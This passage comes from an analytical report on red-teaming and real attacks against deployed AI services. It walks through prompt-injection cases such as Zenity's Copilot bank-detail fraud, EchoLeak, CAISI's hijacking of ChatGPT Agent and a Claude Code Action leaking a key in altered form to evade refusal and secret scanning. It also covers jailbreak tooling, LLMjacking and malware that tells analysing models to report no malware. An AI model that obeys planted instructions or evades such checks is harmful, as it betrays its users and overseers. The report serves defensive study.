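A product built on a language model usually joins several texts into one input: the developer's instructions, the user's question and any material the product has fetched to help with the answer. Engineers call this use of fetched material retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model cannot reliably tell which parts of the input it should take instructions from. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into a part of the input they control, and the model follows them as if they came from the developer or the user.

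In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions as a user of the product. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants them in an email, web page or document that the product later fetches for someone else.

The earlier definition of an evasion example needs only small changes to fit. Let *i* be the developer's instructions, *q* the user's question and *d* the fetched material, so that the model's output is *f*(*i*, *q*, *d*). An indirect injection is a piece of material *d′* such that

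*d′* ∈ *S* and *f*(*i*, *q*, *d′*) ∈ *T*.

Here *S* contains the texts the attacker can get into the model's input, such as emails that pass the spam filter and don't alarm the recipient. *T* can contain a false statement or, if the product lets the model use tools, an action such as sending a file. The attacker has to write *d′* without knowing the exact wording of *q*, much as the designer of a printed patch doesn't know the camera's angle. The output can also vary between runs, so an injection works with some probability.

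Permissions matter even more in generative AI services. Microsoft's team needed a login before it could read anything in Azure. An assistant that answers questions about a mailbox already has its user's access, and an outsider who gets an instruction into text it reads can use that access without logging in. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may output anything, including any private information in its input. Google considers prompt injection a much greater risk now that AI agents, which are models that act through tools, carry out multi-step business tasks instead of only answering questions.

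### Microsoft's hundred products

Bullwinkel and colleagues worked on Microsoft's AI Red Team, which by October 2024 had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. Some products were models that customers reach through a cloud address, and others were complete systems built around a model, such as assistants and plugins. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many operations succeeded or how many combined a conventional flaw with an attack on a model, so the totals do not show how often such products fail.

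The team describes every attack under five headings. The table applies them to two of the paper's examples.

| Heading | Meaning | Email assistant | Video service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The product under test | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | An application that processes videos |
| Actor | The person the team imitates | A scammer | A hostile user |
| Techniques | The attack steps, with ATT&CK or ATLAS entries where they exist | Instructions hidden in an email | Scanning, then exploiting a known flaw |
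| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model confuses instructions with data | An outdated component |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The user follows a malicious link | The attacker gains higher privileges |

The email assistant is a hypothetical example, while the video service comes from a real operation. The scheme separates impact from technique, so it could record the 2020 Azure exercise's outage, which none of MITRE's eight techniques covers.

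The actor a red team simulates need not be hostile. In one of the paper's five case studies, the team played an ordinary user who asked an image generator for pictures of, for example, a secretary and a boss. The team generated 50 images per prompt and recorded the genders by hand. Another case study examined how a chatbot answers people in distress. In a third, which was closer to crime, the team got a language model to run a scam and connected it to speech software so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The other two, a picture that got a model to break its rules and the flaw in the video service, are more relevant to combined exercises.

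### Why the team seldom needs gradients

Microsoft's team found that basic methods often work as well as methods that use gradients, the slopes the attacker followed in the payment example, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods need a lot of computing power and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial services do not give. The model is also only one part of a product, and another part may be easier to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that real attackers also tend to use simpler methods.

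In one exercise, the team tested a model that takes a picture and a question and answers in text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team asked in the question, but often complied when the team put the instructions into the picture as text. In the 2020 exercise on Microsoft's edge product, the red team had needed an automated loop to fool an image model.

Researchers have also used gradients to search for strings of characters that make a language model comply with a request when an attacker adds them to it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, people on online forums share handwritten jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) much more widely than they share these strings.

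A more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways. Large models often understand instructions in encodings such as base64, which turns data into a string of letters and digits, while small models may not. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, which may also make them more open to jailbreaks.

The advice to try simple methods first is sensible, but it rests mostly on experience. The paper gives no success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same product. The advice also applies less well to a model like the one that placed containers in Azure, which took resource requests as input and could not follow written instructions.

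The paper gives only one sentence to the operation that most resembles the Azure exercise. The team first used prompt injections in languages that are scarce in training data to learn the names of internal functions in the product's code. It then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, ran the script and exfiltrated private user data. Reconnaissance, running code and exfiltration are ordinary stages of an intrusion, but the team carried out the first two through the model, using injections it wrote by hand. The paper does not name the product or say whose data it was.

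### An old flaw in a video service

In the video case, the team exploited the application's outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for reading and converting video, rather than attacking a model. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Internal systems often block connections from the internet but accept them from the company's own servers, so the forged requests can reach systems that the outsider cannot.

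The published procedure has four steps:

1. The team scanned the services that the application used.
2. It prepared a malicious playlist file, a small file that normally tells a video player where to find the parts of a video.
3. It sent the file to the service.
4. It watched for a reply from the API that contained details of internal resources.

The paper classifies these steps under three ATT&CK techniques: scanning, exploiting a public-facing application, and exploiting a flaw to gain higher privileges. It lists the impact as privilege escalation, but the accompanying text says only that an attacker might have been able to reach internal resources. As with the Azure outage, the team had stronger evidence for the weakness than for the resulting harm.

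The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage from the next one, because an attacker who takes control of FFmpeg still cannot use it to contact internal systems. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that developers can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and Anderson similarly had difficulty defining a patch for a model.

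Another old type of weakness affected GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Outside researchers found that they could reconstruct the text of an answer from the lengths of the encrypted pieces in which it arrived. The leak came from how the service sent its data, so better training of the model would not have helped. In a summary of the paper for business leaders, Microsoft warns that discussions of AI security often overlook such existing flaws.

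### How Zenity turned Copilot against its user

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In August 2024 the security vendor Zenity showed how an outsider could make it give a user the wrong bank details for a payment. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, and Tamir Ishay Sharbat hosted the session at the Black Hat security conference, according to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*. The exercise is case AML.CS0026 in MITRE ATLAS and has fourteen steps. The last column of the table is inferred from what each step involves.

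| Steps | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers learned that Copilot indexes every email a user receives, even unopened ones | Reconnaissance of an AI feature |
| 2–4 | They used Copilot and probed it to learn how it marks the parts of its input and which tools it has | Model-specific |
| 5–6 | They wrote text that a question about bank details would retrieve, and tested instructions on a separate instance of Copilot | Model-specific |
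| 7–8 | They emailed the text to a user at the target organisation and disguised the malicious part | Conventional, as in phishing |
| 9–10 | The text stayed in the index, and Copilot retrieved it as if it were an excerpt from a real document | Model-specific |
| 11–12 | The planted instructions made Copilot ignore its other sources | Model-specific |
| 13 | Copilot's answer carried a reference that made it look trustworthy | Model-specific |
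| 14 | The user might send money to the attacker's account | Conventional fraud, not carried out |

The attacker's only foothold was an email in the user's inbox. MITRE's title for the case describes Copilot as an insider. Fraudsters have long emailed companies false bank details, but an employee who reads such an email can see who sent it. Here, Copilot presented the false details as the answer to the employee's own question, with a reference that seemed to support them.

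Zenity could develop its attack on a separate instance of Copilot, where the victim's security staff could not see the failed attempts. This instance served the same purpose as the replica in the Azure exercise, but it was the real product. Anyone who can buy a cloud assistant can develop an attack this way, although the victim's settings, stored documents and software version may differ from those of the attacker's instance.

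Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* separates attacks that start from outside with no account, such as the payment exercise, from "post-compromise" attacks, a form of assumed breach in which the attacker already controls an employee's account. In one post-compromise attack, a tool used Copilot to find the employee's closest contacts and write each of them a phishing message in the employee's own style. This required a conventional account takeover but, unlike the payment exercise, no prompt injection, because Copilot was doing a normal task for what looked like its normal user.

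MITRE does not name the target organisation or say how often the attack worked. An invented example shows which numbers would matter. Suppose Copilot retrieves the planted email for 60% of questions about a supplier's bank details, the instructions work in half of those cases, and the user pays without checking 30% of the time. Each question then leads to a false payment with probability

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09.

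If the attacker emails twenty people who each ask once, and their chances are independent, the probability of at least one false payment is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. Halving the success rate of the injection would lower this only to about 60%. If staff had to confirm new bank details by telephone, and only 2% skipped the call, the probability would fall to about 11%. As with a fixed limit on promised cores in Azure, a check outside the model can do more than a moderate improvement to the model.

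In a reply quoted in the ATLAS entry, Microsoft said it was investigating and continuously improving its protections, but announced no specific fix. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security used another email against Copilot in an attack they called EchoLeak. Instructions planted in the email made Copilot search the user's data and leak it through web requests, without the user opening the email or clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which received a CVE number, and MITRE ATLAS records no evidence that criminals had used it. Zenity also extracted customer data from a customer service agent it had built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Microsoft fixed that too, but MITRE cautions that different prompts may still work. In July 2026, Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported a disclosure that hidden instructions in a Word document could alter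 later files and copy themselves into them.

### A government exercise on ChatGPT Agent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The agent can use a computer and visit websites where its user is logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the main account of the exercise, which combined conventional flaws with an attack on a model.

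CAISI's team had experts in both cybersecurity and agent security. It used early access from OpenAI to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. The team found two new software vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI initially thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless, but then found that it could bypass those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which planted content makes an agent act for the attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of CAISI's report.

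CAISI's chain is one of the best arguments for a combined exercise, because a conventional tester working alone might well have classified the flaws as harmless. The order also differs from the Azure case, where the intruders used a login to reach the materials for attacking the model. In CAISI's chain, the attack on the model made the software flaws usable.

OpenAI does not report how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on. If attempts were independent, an attacker making four would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. However, an attack that depends on a user's settings might always work against some people and never against others. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, also warn that a measured success rate applies to one session and may not be reproducible.

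OpenAI is reporting on the failure of its own product, so it has a reason to stress the quick repair but little reason to invent the flaws. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI worked with OpenAI to identify security issues and refers readers to the company for details.

### Exercises published in 2026

The closest example from a cloud provider in 2026 is a laboratory attack by Microsoft's Defender security researchers on Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, can run automated jobs when somebody posts a comment or proposes a change, and the Action adds an AI coding agent to those jobs. The exercise is case AML.CS0067 in MITRE ATLAS.

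The researchers began with a conventional step, studying the product's code to see how the agent's tools ran. They found that the agent's commands ran in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, but its tool for reading files did not. They then posted a prompt, disguised as a request for a compliance review, in GitHub content that the job would process. The agent followed the prompt, read a secret key from its own running environment and output the key in a slightly altered form. The alteration avoided both a refusal by the model and detection by GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets.

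The key gave access to Anthropic's API. Unlike the Azure exercise, which started with a valid account, this one ended with the researchers obtaining a credential. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by stopping the tool from reading the sensitive files. MITRE's entry does not include a success rate or the number of real projects at risk.

A month earlier, the same Microsoft group had published a flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. A search tool in the framework ran part of its input as program code, so a single injected prompt could run code on the host machine. Running untrusted input as code is an old programming mistake, but the model gave attackers a new way to exploit it. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

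*Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a year of operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team against deployed agents. The team's most reliable way in was prompt injection through outside content. Many of the highest-impact attacks depended on learning details of the system's design, which the team often got by asking the system. The team also frequently bypassed steps where a person was supposed to approve an action. In several engagements, an outside input led to exfiltration or lateral movement even though the user had only started the agent.

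That is good evidence that an attack on a model can now replace much of a conventional intrusion. The example in the first version of Microsoft's taxonomy, published in April 2025, was a walk-through of how an attacker could corrupt an agent's memory and use it to exfiltrate data (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). The 2026 version draws on real operations, but Microsoft describes their results as "high frequency" without giving counts.

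Zenity's AgentForger attack of 2026 exploited a conventional web flaw, and the agent behaved as designed. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, one successful phishing message could make an employee unknowingly launch an attacker-controlled agent in ChatGPT Workspace Agents. The flaw was a request forgery, in which a link makes the victim's browser send a request the victim did not intend. SecurityWeek reports that the agent then received commands by email and sent back the results. Zenity disclosed the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June.

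Two papers from mid-2026 treat combined exercises as a practice that has yet to become normal. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US government fund regular exercises against leading AI companies, in which a team would break into the infrastructure and then tamper with a model's development. It cites as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and exposed weak defences across the government. *AI Integrity* acknowledges uncertainty about how to test one important attack, the poisoning of data used in a model's first stage of training.

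*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes a useful test for when a scenario about a model counts as a security finding. The tester must show a feasible path for an attacker to influence the model and connect the resulting behaviour to a failure of the system's intended function. CAISI's chain meets this test fairly easily. Zenity's payment exercise shows the path and the false answer, but the payment is hypothetical.

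Other official exercises have had a narrower target. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an event at which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested generative AI applications for data leaks. In NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI discusses a contest to develop new attacks on AI models and their defences. Such competitions can gather many more attempts than a small team, but they do not test whether a weakness in the model leads to one in the surrounding network.

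### Where evasion examples still appear

Evasion attacks in the older sense have become rare among newly published cases. MITRE ATLAS gained 23 case studies between January and July 2026, and in none of them was the attacker's final aim to make a classifier return a wrong label. In the case closest to the older exercises, researchers at the company Skyld recovered image models from the Google Photos Android app, including some stored without encryption. This gave them the white-box access that an evasion attack needs, without breaking into any Google server, but the case study does not go on to an evasion attack.

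Red teams still use evasion attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a tool that runs these attacks on traditional models and prompt injections on generative ones through a single interface. The tool's targets range from image classifiers to multi-agent systems.

Attacks on language models can also involve evasion. Many products put a guardrail in front of the model, often a smaller classifier that screens the input for injections and jailbreaks. An attacker can try to evade this classifier much as in the payment service case. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which altered inputs got past widely used guardrails, in some cases every time. EchoLeak also had to get past Copilot's defences against prompt injection before its instructions could take effect.

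Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a visual version of the problem. Microsoft's 2026 taxonomy describes text too small for a person to read, items placed outside the visible part of the window, and images with instructions inside them. Like the altered pictures in earlier exercises, this material can look harmless to a person. But the attacker does not have to move a model's score past a threshold, because the agent reads the instructions and follows them.

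## What real intruders have done to cloud AI services

Real intruders have carried out most of the conventional steps in these exercises, and some have made a great deal of money by fooling deployed models. The public record contains much less about the unusual step in Microsoft's 2020 exercise, which was using a copy of a model to find inputs that would fool the real one.

### Storm-2949's theft from Microsoft 365 and Azure

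In May 2026 Microsoft described how a group it tracks as Storm-2949 broke into an unnamed organisation's cloud accounts and copied as much sensitive data as it could.

The intruders got logins by abusing self-service password reset, which lets employees set a new password without the help desk. Microsoft believes they started a reset in an employee's name and then talked the employee into approving the security prompts, for example by posing as IT support. The intruders then changed the password, deleted the employee's registered phone numbers and email addresses, and registered their own phone, which locked the employee out. They did this to several people, including IT staff and senior managers.

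They then downloaded files from the victims' cloud storage, in one case thousands in a single action. Some of the accounts also had privileged roles in Azure, where the intruders wanted the data in one production web application. They could not reach it directly, and breaking into several smaller applications around it did not help. But one account owned a key vault, which stores passwords and other secrets. The intruders took four minutes to change the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets, which Microsoft believes included the login for the production application. They also opened a database firewall and the storage accounts to their internet addresses, and downloaded data over several days.

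This matches the valid account, the search for files and the exfiltration in the Azure exercise. The similarity ends there, because Microsoft mentions no machine-learning model in its description of the attack. But an intruder who downloads whole storage accounts also gets any model files and training data inside them, and can decide later what is valuable, whereas in the exercise somebody had to recognise that the training data was worth taking.

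The case supports the premise of an assumed breach, since these intruders got one login after another by talking to people. But an exercise that starts from that premise leaves out the initial sign-in, where a method that resists phishing might have stopped this attack. The case also supports Anderson's advice about permissions. The intruders could not add their own credentials to an application's identity, or read the vault from a virtual machine they had taken over, because in each case the identity they were using lacked the permissions.

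An older case in MITRE ATLAS comes closer to an AI target, although the intruder was a security researcher. In April 2020, anyone could register an account on a private code repository belonging to the face recognition company Clearview AI. The researcher found production credentials there and keys to cloud storage that held about 70,000 video samples. MITRE warns that someone with access to the training data could cause the deployed model to misclassify. They would have to either change the data, which requires write access, or train a proxy model on it, and the researcher did neither.

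### Exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. By design, its job interface runs any code it receives without requiring a login. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says users should run it only inside a protected network, but many clusters are reachable from the internet.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had been exploiting such clusters for at least seven months. It estimated the value of the compromised machines, not the damage, at almost $1 billion. Anyscale fixed four of the five flaws researchers had reported but disputes that the fifth, the missing login, is a flaw. Users therefore have no corrected version to install, and some security scanners skip the problem because it is disputed.

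*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a further campaign, which Oligo found in November 2025. The attackers submitted jobs to open Ray clusters and used Ray's scheduler to spread their software to every machine. They mined cryptocurrency, held their processor use to about 60% to avoid attention, and shut down rival gangs' miners. On 5 November GitLab removed the account they used to distribute the software, and by 10 November they were using GitHub. When their repository there went down on 17 November, they opened another the same day.

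Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand when Oligo first looked. They also call the growth tenfold, which is inconsistent with an increase from a few thousand. The new total includes decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. There is strong evidence that the attacks were real and widespread, but the number of victims is unknown.

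According to Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure*, the group also took cloud tokens, source code, proprietary AI models and datasets. This is the best evidence in this report that criminals steal the kinds of files Microsoft's team wanted. The group needed no account, so its way in was more like Trend Micro's open registries than the Azure exercise. It could use a stolen model to prepare evasion examples in private, but the income Lumelsky and Elbaz could trace came from mining.

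### Running models at someone else's expense

In LLMjacking, an intruder uses stolen credentials to run language models on the victim's cloud account. The security company Sysdig reported it in May 2024, after finding intruders who quietly checked which models an account could use and then set up a server that passed on requests from other people, which let them sell access. Sysdig estimated that using a single model could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. In September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the figure at more than $100,000 a day and reported that the buyers included people banned by their AI provider and people in countries under sanctions. Both figures are worst-case estimates at 2024 prices.

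The most detailed recent case is in CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. In May 2026 an intruder with a long-term key to a customer's cloud account tried to run the provider's models. The provider refused, partly because nobody had submitted a form describing the customer's intended use. The stolen account had administrator rights, so the intruder created a temporary session with the same rights, gave it a name that looked like an ordinary login, and probably used the provider's website to submit the form. The intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limit stopped them.

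The requests varied widely in length and in the model specified, which suggests that the intruder was reselling access. CrowdStrike does not report the cost, which is hard to estimate from the number of requests because many of them produced error messages.

Defenders can detect stolen access to AI services partly by watching the bill. Shivam (2026) notes in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that a sudden rise in requests to a model, or a burst from an unfamiliar region, may be suspicious even though a single request is not.

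CrowdStrike also sorts the ATLAS techniques it observes by tactic. Over the year, 16% fell under AI Model Access and 8% under Impact, where the most common technique was deliberately running up the victim's AI costs. These are shares of techniques, and they include cases where attackers used AI as a tool, so they don't show what share of intrusions touched a victim's model.

LLMjacking shares two steps with the Azure exercise: using a valid account and gaining access to a running model. The intruder has no reason to fool the model, because the intruder's customers are paying for correct answers.

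### Incidents that combine an intrusion with an attack on a model

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 served customers who wanted a model to break its safety rules, which requires an attack on the model itself. The group's members collected credentials that Azure customers had accidentally made public and used them to get into generative AI accounts. They also built tools that bypassed the safety restrictions of the Azure OpenAI service and supplied these to users, who made, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft took the group to court, and MITRE added the case to ATLAS in June 2026.

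This case is the closest real counterpart to a combined exercise. The group used a stolen account to reach the model and jailbreak tools to make it do what its owner had forbidden. MITRE does not describe how the tools worked, so it is unclear from this case whether the group wrote its jailbreaks by hand or searched for them automatically.

In July 2025 someone used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the extension for Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q. The code would have started an AI agent on users' computers with instructions to delete their files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version four days later and withdrew it the following week. According to Amazon, a syntax error stopped the code from running. The altered extension would have given the agent these instructions directly, so the intruder did not need to trick the model.

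Companies have also copied models by querying them, as Landers and Pearce did with Proofpoint's filter, but on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on its model Claude's answers. It counted about 16 million queries from about 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A monitor that checks each account separately could easily miss the copying. The aim was to reproduce Claude's abilities rather than to find inputs that fool it, although a copy could serve both purposes.

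The table compares four of these incidents with the steps of Microsoft's 2020 exercise.

| Step in the Azure exercise | Storm-2949 | Ray attackers | LLMjacking, May 2026 | Storm-2139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter with a valid account | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Find models or training data | None reported | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Copy data out | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported |
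| Prepare the attack on the model | None reported | None reported | None reported | Built jailbreak tools |
| Reach a running model | None reported | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Make the model err | None reported | None reported | None reported | Got past its safety rules |

Real intruders have done something like every step, but none of these four did them all.

### Two frauds against face checks

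Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, according to MITRE ATLAS. The state checked identities through ID.me, a company whose automated system compared a photo of an identity document with a selfie. The man collected real people's details, obtained forged driving licences that combined those details with photographs of himself in wigs, and wore the matching wig for each selfie. The state approved dozens of the claims, and he withdrew at least $3.4 million. ID.me and the state eventually noticed, and in May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

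The face comparison was correct, since the selfie and the licence showed the same man, but the system wrongly accepted the licence.

The fraud in China against a tax office's face check was larger. Two people began it in 2018 and collected $77 million. They bought personal details and high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market, then registered accounts with the tax system in the victims' names. They also bought cheap modified phones and software that turns a still photograph into a video with blinking eyes. A virtual camera app fed the video to the face check, which accepted it, and the pair used a shell company to send false invoices.

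iProov's red team followed much the same route in 2024, with better face-swapping software and no need for modified phones. The exercise therefore tested a method that criminals had already used, which made it a realistic test.

Others now sell the method as a tool, so buyers do not have to know how a face model works. In October 2024, researchers at Cato Networks reported one such tool, ProKYC, which creates forged identity documents and deepfake selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services.

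The man in California used wigs, and the fraud in China relied on ordinary software for making a photograph look alive. Both frauds met the earlier definition, with an *x′* in *S*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) in *T*, but the perpetrators found *x′* by thinking about what the check was supposed to establish, not by searching a model for weaknesses.

### The case against computing gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that such cases are typical and that research on attacking models has drifted away from what attackers do. Hyrum Anderson, who had worked on Microsoft's 2020 exercise, was by then at the security company Robust Intelligence. The team reviewed all 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, 63% used image data, and only 20% ran experiments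 on real machine-learning systems.

The argument rests mainly on three case studies.

#### Facebook's four layers

Facebook had four layers of defence against spam, whereas research papers usually assume a single classifier that blocks or allows each post. The automation layer looked for scripts and bots, the access layer for fake or stolen accounts, and the activity layer for accounts that behaved unlike normal users, for example by posting too fast. Only the last, the application layer, judged the content itself, and this is where the deep-learning models that researchers often attack are most useful.

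A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually cannot tell which one caught them. Facebook may also respond differently from one attempt to the next, by deleting the post, banning the user, asking for proof that they are human, or waiting. An automated query loop, like the one Microsoft's team ran against a public image model, depends on clear answers to many similar queries. Facebook's responses are unclear, and its automation layer is meant to stop the queries.

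Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when ordinary users cannot see how it works and get only delayed or indirect feedback. The model that placed containers in Azure fits this description fairly well. Anderson's team worked around this by training a replica, which required internal data.

#### A hundred phishing pages

The second case study looked for evasion examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to judge screenshots of web pages. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those imitating the 40 most popular targets, it was uncertain about 9,174 and passed them to human analysts. Two researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages before they had found 100 that might be evasion examples.

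The phishers used simple tricks in the 100 pages, sometimes more than one per page. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20 and left out the company's name in 16. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these methods were unlikely to have come from gradient computations, but said they could not be certain.

The sample's larger weakness is that it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A really good evasion example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that calculated attacks are rare. According to MITRE's entry on the same incident, the altered logos did fool the model that looks for imitations of brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the pages.

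#### A contest with seven detectors

The third case study is a competition from 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter them, without changing how they looked, until seven detectors each gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1. They had 42 days and could see the probabilities. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they used.

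| Place | Queries | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two Kaspersky scientists, who finished on the last day |
| Second | 343 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated |

The winners had planned to copy the detectors by querying them. They dropped the idea when they saw that the leading team had made only a few hundred queries, and the winners instead relied on their knowledge of web pages. They needed fewer than five queries for each successful evasion, compared with about 143 for the fourth team.

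Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to show that query counts leave out the time and skill an attack requires. The time is hard to measure here, because the winners said they had waited to see how their rivals did, so the 42 days include time spent waiting. The contest also gives some support to the opposite view, since the fourth team got the same perfect result with apparently little human effort. A criminal who pays nothing for queries might well prefer that team's method.

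#### The economics

The argument underlying the case studies is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that defenders should spend money first on the attacks they are likely to face. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that finding an input that evades a model is cheap, and that the costly part is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious features in common.

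A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a phisher earns *B* from each page that gets past a filter. Guesswork succeeds with probability *p*. An automated tool succeeds with probability *q* but costs *F* to build. Leaving running costs aside, the tool pays for itself once the number of pages *N* satisfies

*N* > *F* / (*B*(*q* − *p*)).

If *F* is $20,000, *B* is $10, *q* is 50% and *p* is 30%, the phisher needs more than 10,000 pages. If a better filter cuts the success rate of guesswork to 10% without affecting the tool, the threshold falls to 5,000 pages. Even if guesswork never worked, it would fall only to 4,000. If the tool cost only $2,000 to build, the threshold would be 1,000 pages, even if guesswork still succeeded 30% of the time.

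Attack tools may be getting easier to make. CrowdStrike reports that language models now let less skilled intruders write fairly robust scripts, but its examples are ordinary intrusion scripts, and it does not mention tools for evading classifiers.

### Testing what attackers will do next

One reply is that a red team that copies only past attackers will not prepare its employer for new kinds of attack. Many researchers think a security test should assume the worst case, because nobody can rule out a capable attacker targeting the model. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this for research. They also endorse a proactive approach, in which designers imagine the attacker, simulate the attack and build a defence if the damage would be serious. They want designers to consider the costs to both attacker and defender at every step, and they think it reasonable for a company with a limited budget to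 deal with common threats first.

In June 2021, Anderson had argued for preparing early when he spoke to Security Unlocked. He distinguished a risk, which exists wherever someone could exploit a model, from a threat, which exists only when someone is doing so. He said people who post forbidden content or commit fraud already attack models, often without knowing that there is a model. He had not seen sophisticated algorithms widely used for these attacks, and he thought this was because guessing was easier.

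He then predicted that as defenders block attacks that rely on guesswork, attackers will have more reason to use a reliable algorithmic method. The tools are already open source, and he expected attackers to use them once they become the "lowest hanging fruit." He did not know whether this would take one year or five.

Anderson thought it was too early to build detectors for attacks nobody had made yet, but a good time to decide how to manage the risk. A company that builds such a detector is guessing, he said, and the attacker will choose a different attack. On this view, an exercise like the one on Azure is useful mainly for showing the owner which model could cause an outage. The fixes he recommended afterwards, tighter permissions and sanity checks on the model's decisions, would help whichever method an attacker chose.

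### Whether the forecast has come true

None of the real incidents that MITRE ATLAS summarises in its July 2026 release involves an attacker who used a model's gradients or an automated query loop to make an evasion example. MITRE still grades white-box optimisation and black-box transfer as Demonstrated rather than Realized.

CrowdStrike's figures show a similar pattern. Its list of the most frequent ATLAS techniques up to June 2026 includes valid accounts, phishing, compromised AI software and stolen credentials, but neither model evasion nor crafted adversarial data. The list covers only the top techniques, so rarer ones could be missing. CrowdStrike also monitors its customers' computers and cloud accounts, where it would be unlikely to notice a payment altered to fool a bank's fraud model.

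Some attackers have started to target models on purpose, which is part of what Anderson expected. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described malware called Skynet. Its author had written a message by hand telling any language model that analysed the malware to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message did not work on the models that Check Point tried, and the malware seemed unfinished.

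Anderson expected algorithmic attacks once the easier routes closed, and those routes are still open. Valid accounts remained the most common way for intruders to get in among the ATLAS techniques that CrowdStrike tracked. Lumelsky and Elbaz found far more exposed Ray servers in 2025 than Oligo had found in 2024. The absence of algorithmic attacks so far is therefore weak evidence against Anderson's forecast. Gartner made a bolder prediction in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022, and nothing in these records comes near that.

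Some attacks may also have gone unrecognised, since an attacker can search for evasion examples offline. Apruzzese and colleagues hope that forensic methods will one day distinguish a calculated evasion example from a lucky guess, but they write that for now the only way to be completely certain is to ask the attacker.

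## How the exercises are planned, run and reported

In July 2026 MITRE added AI red teams to the defences it recommends in ATLAS. Its entry divides an exercise into planning, execution and reporting, and lists what a team should decide or record at each stage. Few published exercises include that much detail, so the entry is a useful standard for judging them.

### Choosing a harm to attempt

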